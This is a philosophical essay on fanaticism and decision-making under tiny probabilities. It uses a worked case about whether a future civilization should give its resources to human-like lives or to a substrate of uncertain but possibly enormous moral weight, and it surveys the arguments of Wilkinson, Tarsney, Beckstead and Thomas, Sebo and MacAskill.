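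Philosophers have examined this idea in a case called Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007 and Nick Bostrom turned into a dialogue in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to return the next day with something worth far more. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger promises a reward large enough to make up for the low odds.

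*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) continues the dialogue. Pascal gives a credence of 1/(10^6 × (*x* + 1,000)) that the mugger will deliver *x* days of bliss, so the expected amount is less than a millionth of a day however large *x* is. The mugger answers that for any promise of *x* days, another 2^*x* people are silently promising the same. Pascal's total expected bliss is now infinite, even after he divides it by 10^18 because the story sounds crazy. He can repair the formula by replacing *x* with 2^*x*. But the mugger objects that Pascal was happy with the old formula until it gave the wrong answer and has no independent reason for the new one, and Pascal concedes this.

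Applied to moral weights, the proposal would cap anyone's credence in a weight of *w* at 1/*w*. In the worked case, this would lower the credence to one in a trillion and the substrate's expected value to 1, the same as that of human-like lives. The cap isn't strict enough over a whole distribution. If the probability of exceeding *w* is 1/*w*, the distribution is Pareto with exponent 1, and its mean is infinite. To keep the mean finite, credence would have to fall faster than weight rises, and the civilization would need a reason to assign credences that way.

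Hiller and Hasan point out that a mugger with unlimited powers would have little reason to ask for Pascal's wallet, so asking for it is evidence against having those powers. No similar evidence counts against the substrate, because its weight depends on facts about consciousness rather than on anyone's promise.

A steep fall in credence is also hard to justify for some of the ways extreme weights could arise. Suppose that pooling the resources for *N* human-sized minds produces one giant mind with the welfare of *N*^*a* humans, where nobody has measured the exponent *a*. If *N* is a trillion, an exponent of 2 yields 10^12 times as much welfare per unit of resource, and an exponent of 3 yields 10^24 times as much. To keep the higher exponent from contributing more to the expected weight, the civilization would need enough confidence, without any measurement, to consider it at least a trillion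 times less likely than the lower one.

Someone could still look at the substrate and honestly report a credence below one in a trillion. Doubts about machine consciousness probably don't justify a figure that low by themselves. In *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the philosopher describes a simple model that combines leading theories of consciousness, which he calls a proof of concept. The model put the chance of conscious AI by 2030 below one in 1,000 only under surprisingly bold assumptions. Even if one in 1,000 is right, doubts about extreme weight would have to lower the credence by a further factor of a billion. They might, because an extreme weight requires far more than consciousness, but the case for so low a credence has to come from an account of welfare, since the size of the weight can't establish it alone.

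### Do opposite hypotheses cancel?

Hiller and Hasan's own solution is to keep expected value but also count the remote benefits of refusing the mugger. It resembles the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, which is that a god who rewards belief is no more likely than one who rewards disbelief. In the dialogue, a stranger suggests that somebody else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing the mugger. This is wildly improbable, but Pascal has no reason to think it less probable than the mugger keeping his promise. The mugger mentioned only the remote possibilities that favor paying. Once Pascal also counts the equally remote ones that favor refusing, they cancel, and refusing has the higher expected value because he keeps his 10 livres.

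Hiller and Hasan don't think small probabilities should be ignored in general. A short drive has a tiny chance of making climate change worse and an even smaller chance of making it better. The two chances don't cancel out, so the risk still counts. Their solution works only when a person has no evidence favouring one side over the other.

For the worked case, this means asking whether human-like lives could also have some hidden, enormous value. The case excludes this possibility by assuming that their value is certainly 1. Suppose the civilization drops this assumption and gives a one-in-a-million credence to the hypothesis that human-like lives yield 10^12 more than expected. Their expected value becomes 1,000,001, against 1,000,000 for the substrate, so they get the whole allocation. (This comparison depends on which unit stays fixed across the hypotheses, because the case measures everything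 in human-like lives.) But a tiny change in credence would reverse the result. If the credence in the substrate's extreme value were higher by one part in 100,000, the substrate would have an expected value of 1,000,010 and would get everything again.

Such an exact balance seems unlikely. Engineers would choose the substrate for its efficiency, and advantages such as cheap upkeep are the same kind of ordinary reason that stops the effects of driving from cancelling out.

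Cancellation is more convincing between two strange substrates with equally weak support. But it only makes the civilization indifferent between those two, and either could still be a better use of resources than human-like lives. Hiller and Hasan's argument justifies dismissing possibilities that someone has made up on the spot, but the case for efficient minds is stronger than that.

### Extreme suffering

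An optimized substrate could also go terribly wrong. Nobody knows how to tell bliss from agony in an unfamiliar kind of mind, and a civilization that misunderstood consciousness might fill the universe with dolorium by mistake. Let *q* be the credence that the substrate yields −10^12. The expected value of giving it everything is then

(10^−6 − *q*) × 10^12.

If *q* is also one in a million, this comes to zero and human-like lives win. If *q* is two in a million, the substrate has an expected value of minus a million. The substrate wins only if the credence in bliss exceeds the credence in agony by more than one in a trillion.

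Many people think that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that, after allowing for moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should get roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. If the factor is 10, a one-in-10-million credence in agony would cancel the substrate's advantage. Human-like lives would then be the better choice if agony made up more than one in eleven of the possibilities in which the substrate feels anything so intense. If the factor is 4, agony would have to make up more than one in five.

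A civilization that set out to create bliss would probably produce it more often than agony. MacAskill expects people to create bad things less often than they pass up chances to create good ones, and notes that the risk of astronomical suffering has proved hard to reduce. He therefore suspects that working to capture the upside is generally the higher priority, though he is far from certain. However, the evolutionary argument that pains are more intense than pleasures favors preventing suffering, and if the Epicureans are right that pleasure has a ceiling, the only minds of extreme moral weight could be those in extreme suffering.

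Of the three objections, this one is the most likely to change the answer in the worked case, because it requires only a modest probability of agony relative to bliss. But tail dominance remains, because a credence of one in ten million would still determine what happens to the universe. The problem of rival substrates also returns, since a one-in-a-trillion chance of much worse suffering could outweigh everything considered so far. If both tails are so fat that each contributes an infinite amount, the expected value is undefined.

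### Insects, microbes and server farms

A dispute about insects and AI systems comes close to this one, though no published dispute concerns exactly this allocation. Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, works out what classical utilitarians should think about very large populations of very small beings. On their view, if ants would have more pleasure in total than humans, creating the ants is better, all else equal. Sebo calls this the "rebugnant conclusion", after Parfit's "repugnant conclusion".

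A companion problem, "Pascal's bugging", involves beings that are very unlikely to be sentient. Sebo imagines a choice between some number of future mammals and a septillion (10^24) times as many microbes. Suppose each microbe has a one-in-a-billion chance of being sentient and, if it is, a trillionth of a mammal's welfare. The microbes' total expected welfare would still be 1,000 times the mammals'. Unlike the mugger's bliss, the microbes would definitely exist; the only doubt is whether they would feel anything.

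Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept both conclusions in theory. In practice, people don't yet know how to give insects good lives, and most insects die young. Keeping humanity going might also lead to far more welfare later, for instance in solar-powered networks of happy artificial minds. Sebo admits that this reply avoids one surprising conclusion by relying on another.

In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review essay in *Ethics*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) complain that Sebo and the philosopher Jonathan Birch repeatedly bring readers close to a radical conclusion and then back away from it. The essay's calculation starts with about 10^19 living insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, their combined capacity equals that of 10 trillion humans, more than a thousand times the number alive. If there is only a 10% chance that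 insects have this capacity, their expected total is still more than a hundred times humanity's.

Much of Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's criticism concerns how to treat the uncertainty. One option is to go by expected weight, and the other is precaution, which here means treating a possible harm as if it will happen. In the worked case, expected weight gives the substrate 10^6, and precaution would give it the full 10^12. Sebo's 2025 book *The Moral Circle* is officially neutral between the two, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find that its chapter titles lean towards precaution. They reply that a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming the harm will occur, and that nobody can consistently assume every possible harm, because some exclude each other. They add that several claims can each be plausible enough to take seriously even when their combination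 is not. These are good objections to this kind of precaution, but they have less force against expected weight, because multiplying the probabilities already allows for an unlikely combination.

They also ask whether Sebo's principles would permit a planet covered in server farms, with a 1% chance of hosting 100 trillion blissful AI minds and a modest human population working as janitors. The expected number of happy minds would be a trillion. Sebo's practical reasons for putting humans first do little to rule this out, because they apply to a species that is still learning how to look after other kinds of minds and might not survive. A civilization dividing up galaxies could have solved both problems. Sebo expects the best long-run population to consist either of far more and far smaller beings than humans or of far fewer and far larger ones.

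Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that certain ethical principles would make humanity a very low priority, but they disagree about what to conclude. One of them (they don't say which) is tempted to accept that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather change the principles. Both doubt that giving up utilitarianism would settle the matter. Like Kagan, they think that whatever puts humans above ants could put other beings above humans, and they find it suspiciously convenient to suppose that the only threshold that matters lies just below us.

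In the interview with Rodriguez, Sebo shares the intuition that a vast insect population is not better off overall than a much smaller human one, but distrusts it because people are bad at responding to very large numbers, favour animals that look like them, and have an obvious interest in the answer. These are fair reasons for suspicion, but they don't show that the intuition is false. A calculation that rests on a guess about what a microbe feels also deserves suspicion.

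Sebo mentions that one could escape Pascal's bugging by rejecting the fanaticism of standard decision theory and setting aside astronomically small probabilities. That might deal with the microbes and the worked case, but not with the insects, because a 10% credence is not small and the insects outweigh humanity through their numbers.

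## Arguments for and against giving tiny probabilities unlimited weight

Anyone who escapes Pascal's bugging by ignoring astronomically small probabilities must deny that a large enough prize can always make up for a low chance of winning it. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, tests this denial with a choice between two charities. A donor has $2,000. One charity would spend it on bednets and would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other studies how to run computations on positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future. The donation has a tiny chance of making this research succeed, which would create infinitely many blissful simulated lives. Wilkinson calls the choice Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who first suggested computing with positronium.

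The research is the better option by expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10^100. The same is true if the number of lives is finite but large enough. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this conclusion can't be right, but argues that every way of avoiding it is worse.

The worked case, which compares a certain 1 with a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion, has the same structure as Dyson's Wager, but its numbers are far less extreme and the doubt has a different source. In Dyson's Wager, the simulated lives will probably never exist, though Wilkinson assumes that they would matter as much as ordinary ones. In the worked case, the minds will exist, and the doubt is about whether they matter. Wilkinson also deliberately spreads the value over many lives, because some people think that a single life can add only a limited amount to the value of the world. The trillion in the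 worked case could come from many minds or from one giant mind.

Maximizing expected value is often a good policy for someone who makes many independent bets, because the wins and losses average out. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and never reach the long run. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, so even long shots will eventually succeed if enough people take them. That reply doesn't apply to a civilization that allocates its galaxies once. Even if many civilizations made the same bet, they would probably all win or all lose, because a substrate that doesn't produce feeling in one galaxy presumably doesn't produce it in another.

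### Fanaticism, anti-fanaticism and permissivism

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) treats fanaticism as a claim about what rationality requires. According to narrow fanaticism, for any outcome *A*, any worse outcome *B*, and any probability *p* above zero, there is some outcome *C* so good that a rational agent must prefer a gamble on *C* to having *A* for certain. The gamble yields *C* with probability *p* or higher, and otherwise *B*.

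Narrow anti-fanaticism is the opposite requirement. For at least one choice of *A*, *B* and *p*, a rational agent must prefer getting *A* for certain to every such gamble with a probability of *p* or lower, however good *C* is. Permissivism denies both requirements. A permissivist might think that rational people may prefer either option, or that they may decline to rank them.

Each thesis has a negative counterpart. Negative fanaticism would require a civilization to give up a guaranteed good future to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible one, such as a universe full of dolorium. Tarsney expects many people to find this easier to accept than the positive version, although the formal arguments apply equally to both.

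Fanaticism doesn't settle the worked case by itself, because it requires only that some prize be large enough to outweigh its small probability. Suppose a civilization maximizes the expected cube root of value. The cube root of 10^12 is 10^4, so the substrate scores 0.01 and human-like lives score 1. The civilization turns the substrate down but is still fanatical, because it would accept the same odds for any prize above 10^18. A civilization that counts value in full up to 10^15 and ignores anything beyond that isn't fanatical, yet it would choose the substrate.

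Most people find fanaticism very hard to believe. Tarsney imagines a gamble that gives up hundreds of millions of years of justice and happiness for a one-in-a-googol (10^−100) chance of something even better, and otherwise ends all life on Earth immediately. Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

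*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) replies that people resist fanaticism more strongly the more they reflect on it. The psychological evidence is a good reason to distrust snap judgments about a one-in-a-million credence, but it doesn't show that someone who understands exactly how small a googolth is would be wrong to refuse the bet.

### A long series of small trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1%, so refusing any one of them seems unreasonably timid. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 happy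 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

The spectrum argument turns this story into a case for fanaticism. It has two premises:

- **Non-Timidity.** There is some fixed percentage, perhaps 1% or much less, such that a rational agent will always accept a cut of that size in the probability of a prize if the prize grows enough in return.
- **Transitivity.** If one gamble is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

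Repeated cuts of 1% eventually bring the probability below any positive number. By transitivity, the last gamble is better than the certain outcome at the start. This argument requires the percentage to stay fixed. If the acceptable cuts kept shrinking, so that the probability went from 1 to 3/4, then 5/8, then 9/16, it would never reach 1/2.

A civilization could make similar trades. It would start with human-like lives that are certain to be worth 1, and each trade would move it to a substrate that is 1% less likely to have its supposed value. The table compares trades that multiply the supposed value by ten with trades that increase it by about 2%.

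| Trades made | Credence | Value if each trade multiplies it by 10 | Value if each trade adds about 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 10^12 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 10^100 | 7.5 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 10^500 | 23,000 |
| 1,375 | 1 in a million | 10^1,375 | 10^12 |

Every trade in both columns raises the expected value, and the 2% trades end at the worked case. But Non-Timidity guarantees only that some increase in value is large enough to justify a little more risk, and a person who accepts that risk for ten times the value might well refuse it for 2% more. With tenfold increases, the value reaches 10^12 after twelve trades, when the credence is still 89%. If physics or the nature of consciousness limits value to about 10^12, the trades have to stop there. The spectrum argument therefore supports the bet in the worked case much less than it supports bets on prizes so large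 that they may be impossible.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to value gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. On a reckless theory, an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite prize is better than any given prize for certain. On a timid theory, there is some point at which no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. If a theory is transitive and never timid, the devil's swaps, each of which slightly lowers the probability of winning in return for a much larger prize, make it reckless. Maximizing expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of goods, and they are not inclined to give up transitivity either.

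Barrett accepts that the trades stop being worthwhile somewhere and compares the problem to the puzzle about heaps of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, no single cut of 1% seems to make a probability negligible, but a long series of cuts does. Barrett therefore limits Non-Timidity to trades that leave the probability above a vague threshold. This explains well why each trade looks attractive but the last gamble doesn't.

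A vague threshold is less helpful to a civilization whose credence lies near it. Barrett cites proposed thresholds ranging from one in 10,000 to one in two quadrillion, and a credence of one in a million falls between them. A borderline judgment here would determine what to do with every reachable galaxy, whereas it usually doesn't matter whether a borderline pile of sand counts as a heap.

### The argument from Anteriority

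Tarsney finds another argument for fanaticism stronger, though not ultimately convincing. Its main premise, Anteriority, is that two prospects are equally good if, in both, every possible individual has the same probability of each kind of life and of never existing. The rationale is that individuals are what matter, so if two prospects are the same for each of them, neither can be better.

The argument also needs transitivity and two modest assumptions. One is that adding enough good lives to any outcome can make it better than any other given outcome. The other is that a prospect is better if each of its possible results is better than each possible result of the alternative. The argument has four steps in the worked case.

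1. Imagine a lottery with a million equally likely results. Each result creates a different population, slightly larger than the one that the human-like option would create for certain, and just as well off.
2. Every result is better than the human-like option, so the lottery is better too.
3. Rearrange the lottery so that all million populations exist together under the first result, and nobody exists under the other 999,999. Each possible person still has a one-in-a-million chance of the same life. By Anteriority, the new lottery is as good as the old one.
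4. By transitivity, a one-in-a-million chance of a million populations, and otherwise an empty universe, is better than one population for certain.

For a smaller probability, the lottery needs more populations. If value is the sum of well-being, the prize in step 4 only has to be slightly more than a million times as good as the human-like option, and the substrate's 10^12 far exceeds that. This argument therefore supports the bet in the worked case much more directly than the spectrum argument does, provided that the extra value comes from additional individuals.

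Step 3 fails if the substrate is one giant mind. That step moves individuals from one result to another without changing anyone's chances. With a single mind, the comparison is between a certain modest value and a small chance of an enormous one. These options give the same individual different chances, so Anteriority doesn't apply. Tarsney notes that the individuals in the formal argument could instead be moments in one life. The argument might then work for a mind that experiences vastly more subjective time, but it wouldn't cover minds whose extra weight comes from more intense experience or higher moral status.

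A fanatic can get around this by comparing outcomes that are certain. Suppose a universe with the giant mind would be at least as good as a universe with all million populations. Replacing the populations with the mind in step 4 then can't make the gamble worse, so a gamble on the mind also beats human-like lives. The only extra principle required is that replacing a possible result with one at least as good never makes a gamble worse. The dispute is then about whether one mind could be that valuable. Anyone who thinks a single life can add only a limited amount of value will deny this, but they would still have to answer the same argument about a swarm of small minds, or about hedonium made of countless separate experiences.

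Tarsney rejects Anteriority, the principle that two options are equally good if they give everyone the same chances, partly because of a case called Great Escape. A black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build one spacecraft, with one of two drives. There are two equally likely physical theories, and Drive 1 works only if the first is true, while Drive 2 works only if the second is true. On the first theory, the universe is huge and almost certainly contains millions of other civilizations. On the second, humanity is probably alone. Everyone's chances are the same whichever drive is built, so Anteriority implies that the two choices are equally good. But Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer Drive 2, because if humanity chose Drive 1 and turned out to be alone, the universe would be left lifeless forever.

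The original lottery in the argument guarantees that somebody will exist, while the rearranged one leaves a 99.9999% chance of an empty universe. Anyone who cares about that difference will reject step 3. A defender of Anteriority can answer that an empty universe is worse for nobody. I find it hard to see how either side could persuade the other without assuming its own conclusion.

Anteriority also produces a contradiction when a lottery has infinitely many possible results. Suppose someone flips a coin until it lands tails, and that a good life is worth +1 and a bad life −1. The table shows each group's total well-being, with a dash where the group doesn't exist.

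| | Tails on flip 1 (probability 1/2) | Tails on flip 2 (1/4) | Tails on flip 3 (1/8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (one person) | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Group 2 (two people) | – | +2 | −2 |
| Group 3 (four people) | – | – | +4 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +1 |

If the pattern continues, with each group twice as large as the one before, the total is always +1. Swapping the good and bad lives makes the total always −1 but changes nobody's chances. The person in group 1, for example, has an even chance of a good or a bad life either way. Anteriority therefore makes the two lotteries equally good, even though one is certain to turn out better. Defenders can restrict Anteriority to lotteries with finitely many results, which is enough for the argument for fanaticism. Tarsney replies that the reason for believing Anteriority had nothing to do with the number of results, so the restriction leaves Anteriority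 without support.

### Lotteries that are better than any of their prizes

Other arguments for fanaticism rely on separability, the principle that distant events nobody can influence shouldn't affect which option is better. Russell (2021) shows in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that this principle also leads to a contradiction. The proof uses a version of the St. Petersburg game, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads and creates 2 happy lives if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected number of lives (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, 1/8 × 8), so the expected number is infinite, although every possible result is finite.

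Call this lottery *W*. Russell adds a bonus coin and uses it to define two more lotteries, *X* and *Y*.

| | Bonus heads, 1 flip | Bonus heads, 2 flips | Bonus heads, 3 flips | Bonus tails, 1 flip | Bonus tails, 2 flips | Bonus tails, 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| *X* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| *Y* | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *X* + *Y* | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

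*X* has a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3 and a 1/8 chance of 7. Each outcome has one life fewer than the equally likely outcome of *W*, so *W* is better than *X*. *W* is better than *Y* for the same reason. By separability, running *W* both here and in a distant galaxy must then be better than running *X* here and *Y* there, but the two combinations create the same number of lives in every column.

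Restricting separability to lotteries with finitely many outcomes removes the contradiction, and the restricted principle still supports fanaticism. Russell calls the situation unstable, because the plausible general principles count against fanaticism while restricted versions count in its favour.

Fanaticism also causes a problem that does not depend on separability. Given a substrate that is better than nothing, a fanatic must accept that there could be a second so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than getting the first for certain, a third so good that a 1/8 chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. For someone who maximizes expected value, the values might be 2, 10, 100 and 2,000. Suppose a lottery gives the first substrate with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. Its 1/4 chance of the second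 substrate makes it better than getting the first for certain, its 1/8 chance of the third makes it better than getting the second for certain, and the same reasoning applies to every later prize. The lottery is therefore better than every prize it could award. Russell and Yoaav Isaacs call such prospects "improper".

A civilization could face something similar if it had two untested substrates, Blue and Green, with independent weights that each followed a distribution of this kind. Suppose it chooses Blue and then learns exactly how much Blue is worth. Whatever the answer, even 10^100, it will want to switch to Green, which is still untested.

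Tarsney uses this pattern to build a money pump, a series of choices that leaves someone worse off than they had to be. The civilization first chooses between ordinary Blue and an improved Blue that is better under every possible result. If it takes improved Blue, it will later be able to switch to Green, and it can foresee that it will. So if ordinary Blue is slightly better than Green, the civilization takes ordinary Blue, although it could have taken improved Blue and kept it. Tarsney thinks a fanatic's best reply is that no rational agent can always avoid such losses when infinitely many results are possible. That reply is coherent, but a fanatic who makes it gives up one of the main reasons for wanting consistent preferences.

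These lotteries need an endless series of better and better outcomes. A civilization that was certain of a limit on value per unit of resource would never face such a lottery, because its resources are finite. But no accepted theory sets such a limit, so being certain of one would be hard to justify.

### Ranking infinite expectations

When several options have infinite expected value, the usual calculation can't rank them. If a substrate's expected weight is infinite, giving it 1% of all resources has the same expected value as giving it everything, and so does flipping a coin to decide whether it gets everything. Giving it everything is therefore no longer the single best option, because every allocation that includes some of the substrate ties for first place.

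Some decision theorists conclude that utility must have an upper limit. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, calls this conclusion premature and proposes using a richer number system, the hyperreals, which includes infinite numbers of different sizes. Each hyperreal can be written as an infinite sequence of ordinary numbers, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents the infinite number ω. Ord gives an endless sum the value that its sequence of running totals represents. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, so that sum is ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω.

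To value the St. Petersburg game, Ord goes through the possible payoffs in order (1, 2, 3, 4 and so on) and adds each one's contribution to the expected value. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, which gives the game a value of log₂ ω, rounded down. This value is infinite but far smaller than ω, and a 50% chance of playing is worth half as much.

The same method can compare the Pareto distributions from the discussion of moral weight. An exponent of 1 gives an expected weight of ln ω, and an exponent of 1/2 gives √ω − 1, which is infinitely larger. The second substrate therefore ranks higher, whereas the two would tie under ordinary expected value. But the method gives odd results for shares of resources. With an exponent of 1/2, it values a 1% share at about a tenth of a full share, even though value is proportional to resources whatever the weight. This happens because the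 calculation stops at payoffs of size ω, and a smaller share reaches that size only at a more extreme weight.

Ord acknowledges that the answer depends on how one arranges the sum. For example, adding up the St. Petersburg game flip by flip gives ω instead of log₂ ω. No one has yet given a principled reason for stopping at ω, and some sums depend on an arbitrary choice in the construction of the hyperreals.

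Ord's proposal weakens the argument that only a limit on utility can make infinite expectations manageable. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) mentions another result that weakens it. The philosopher Zach Goodsell showed that a consistent decision theory can allow unlimited utilities if it gives up one principle about infinite lotteries. Neither result makes fanaticism more intuitive. On Ord's method, the St. Petersburg game is still better than any of its prizes, and a one-in-10^100 chance of ω happy lives is still better than a guarantee of any finite number.

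Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories in general have this last feature, which they call infinity obsession. Barrett adds that infinity obsession would leave people constantly chasing tiny differences in the probability of infinite value. A civilization with this obsession would ignore the trillion in the worked case and look for the substrate most likely to be infinitely valuable.

### Refusing small changes in probability

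Narrow anti-fanaticism applies only when one option is certain. Tarsney points out that real choices rarely include a certain option. A voter's preferred candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning already, and one more vote raises that chance very slightly. Similarly, a civilization might think there is a 50% chance that settlers elsewhere will create 10^12 units of value even if it keeps its human-like lives. Giving up those lives might raise the chance by one in a million. People who refuse the bet in the worked case will probably want to refuse this one too.

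General anti-fanaticism covers both choices. It requires that some guaranteed improvement always be worth more than some small shift in probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however good the better outcome is and however likely it already was. Tarsney shows that this leads to circular preferences. The table illustrates this with three equally likely states, treating a probability of one in three as if it were negligible. The numbers are amounts of value.

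| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After step 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step adds 1 in every state and then takes 4 away in a different one of them. Someone who always prefers a certain gain of 1 to a one-in-three shift in probability will accept all three steps, which take them from 4 for certain to 3 for certain. But they also prefer 4 to 3, so their preferences form a cycle.

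The worked case is large enough to allow a longer version. Suppose a civilization will never give up a certain gain of 1 for a one-in-a-million shift in probability. With a million equally likely states, it starts with 1,000,001 for certain, accepts a million steps, and ends with 1,000,000 for certain. No outcome along the way is worth more than two million, far less than 10^12. Someone who maximizes expected value would narrowly refuse every step, because each one lowers the expected value by 0.000001.

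An anti-fanatic must accept the cycle, deny that getting a better outcome for certain is always preferable, or claim that some outcomes can't be improved. Tarsney thinks accepting the cycle is the least bad option, but still a serious drawback. The cycle's length makes it less harmful in practice, since a civilization that ignored only probabilities below 10^−15 would need at least 10^15 steps to complete it.

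Barrett argues more generally that fanatics face nearly the same consistency problems as moderates, so those problems are no reason to become a fanatic. This is a fair defence against fanaticism, but it doesn't rule out a position between fanaticism and moderation.

Tarsney defends a version of permissivism. The money pump counts against fanaticism, but it supports anti-fanaticism only if a rational agent must be able to rank every pair of options, which Tarsney doubts. On this view, a rational agent may set a high or low upper limit on utility, or may leave some long shots unranked against safe options, but full fanaticism and general anti-fanaticism are both irrational.

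In the worked case, a civilization could then rationally choose either human-like lives or the substrate, but it would have to respect its earlier choices. If it turned down a universe of human-like lives in favour of the substrate and learned nothing new, it couldn't rationally switch later to human-like lives on only 99% of the resources, because it could have had those lives on all of them.

Permissivism gives no guidance to a civilization whose members disagree about the bet, since all of them may be rational. Tarsney argues that people have less freedom to choose in practice than this suggests, because uncertainty about value elsewhere in the universe can make a long shot better by standards that nearly every decision theory accepts.

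## Putting an upper limit on value

A civilization can take seriously the one-in-a-million chance that the substrate would produce a trillion times as much well-being as human-like lives and still refuse the bet in the worked case, if it holds that value has an upper limit. A trillion times the well-being would then be better, but nowhere near a trillion times better. Beckstead and Thomas think this is perhaps the most natural explanation of why an enormous prize might not justify a slightly higher risk. They also describe a variant that leaves value unlimited and instead limits utility, the quantity whose expectation the civilization maximizes. In that variant, a trillion times the well-being is a trillion times as good, but the civilization is extremely averse to risk. The calculation is the same for both versions, and the answer depends mainly on what the limit applies to.

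### Four places for a limit

A limit on how much any one mind can matter would stop a single giant mind from being worth a trillion humans. Like the physical and psychological ceilings on individual minds, it would do little to limit the combined value of vast numbers of small minds. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the value of extra years in one life is limited, and find a limit even less plausible for other goods.

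A limit could instead apply to each kind of mind. Group prioritarianism is similar. A group prioritarian adds up the well-being within each group, transforms each total with a function that rises more and more slowly, and adds the results. Suppose digital minds turn resources into well-being 1,000 times as efficiently as humans. If the function is a square root, the best allocation gives humans about 0.1% of all resources, and if it is a logarithm, humans get half. The allocation also depends on how minds are grouped. If humans and digital minds belong to the same group, the digital minds get everything again.

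Neither of those functions has an upper limit, which matters in the worked case. With a square root, a share *x* for the substrate contributes 10^−6 × √(10^12 × *x*) = √*x*, and human-like lives contribute √(1 − *x*), so the best choice is an even split. But the second substrate on the earlier list, with a value of 10^24 and a credence of one in a trillion, also contributes the square root of its share, and so does every later one. If each substrate is a separate group, a civilization considering 99 of them would give human-like lives 1% of its resources, and that share would keep shrinking as people proposed more substrates.

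*The Saturation View* (MacAskill, 2026), an essay from the research organization Forethought, sets out a theory MacAskill developed with Tarsney that limits total value. MacAskill objects that many theories of population ethics recommend a monoculture. Given fixed resources, these theories rank no population better than one made up of identical copies of a few beings, which in practice probably means hedonium. On the Saturation View, the value of a life or experience also depends on how many similar ones already exist. Near-duplicates add less and less value, and their combined value approaches a bound. Because the variety of possible experiences is also limited, total value is too, and MacAskill concludes that no gamble with a tiny probability can have an arbitrarily high expected value.

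The remaining two limits apply to totals. A civilization could put an upper limit on the value of the difference it makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere, or on the value of the whole universe, including ancient Egypt and every galaxy it will never reach.

### How large a share the substrate gets

Suppose for now that nothing of value exists except what the civilization creates. The difference it makes is then the same as the value of the whole universe. A common curve with an upper limit is

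*u*(*v*) = 1 − exp(−*v*/*B*),

where *v* is the amount of value without any limit and *u* is how much that amount counts. The curve starts at 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it. The number *B* sets how soon it flattens, since it is 63% of the way to the limit when *v* equals *B* and 90% of the way when *v* is 2.3 times *B*. If *B* is 1, a reachable universe full of human-like lives gets 63% of the way to the limit. Giving everything to those lives therefore has an expected utility of 0.63, and giving everything to the substrate has an expected utility of about one in a million.

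Dividing the resources is better than either. Let *W* be the substrate's value if it works (10^12) and *p* the credence that it does (10^−6). If the substrate gets a share *x*, the expected utility is

1 − *p* × exp(−(1 − *x* + *xW*)/*B*) − (1 − *p*) × exp(−(1 − *x*)/*B*).

A slightly larger share helps if the substrate works and costs a little if it doesn't. The best share is the one at which the expected gain and loss from a tiny further increase are equal. Setting the derivative to zero gives

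*x* ≈ (*B*/*W*) × ln(*pW*).

Here ln(*pW*) is the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8. If the formula gives more than 1, the substrate gets everything.

| *B* | Best share for the substrate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 × 10^−11 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10^−8 |
| 1 million | 0.0014% |
| 1 billion | 1.4% |
| 10 billion | 14% |
| 72 billion or more | 100% |

When *B* is 1, the substrate gets roughly a quarter of one galaxy out of 20 billion. If it works, that brings the total within a millionth of the limit, so another quarter of a galaxy would add almost nothing. This reverses Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, in which humans got the tiny share.

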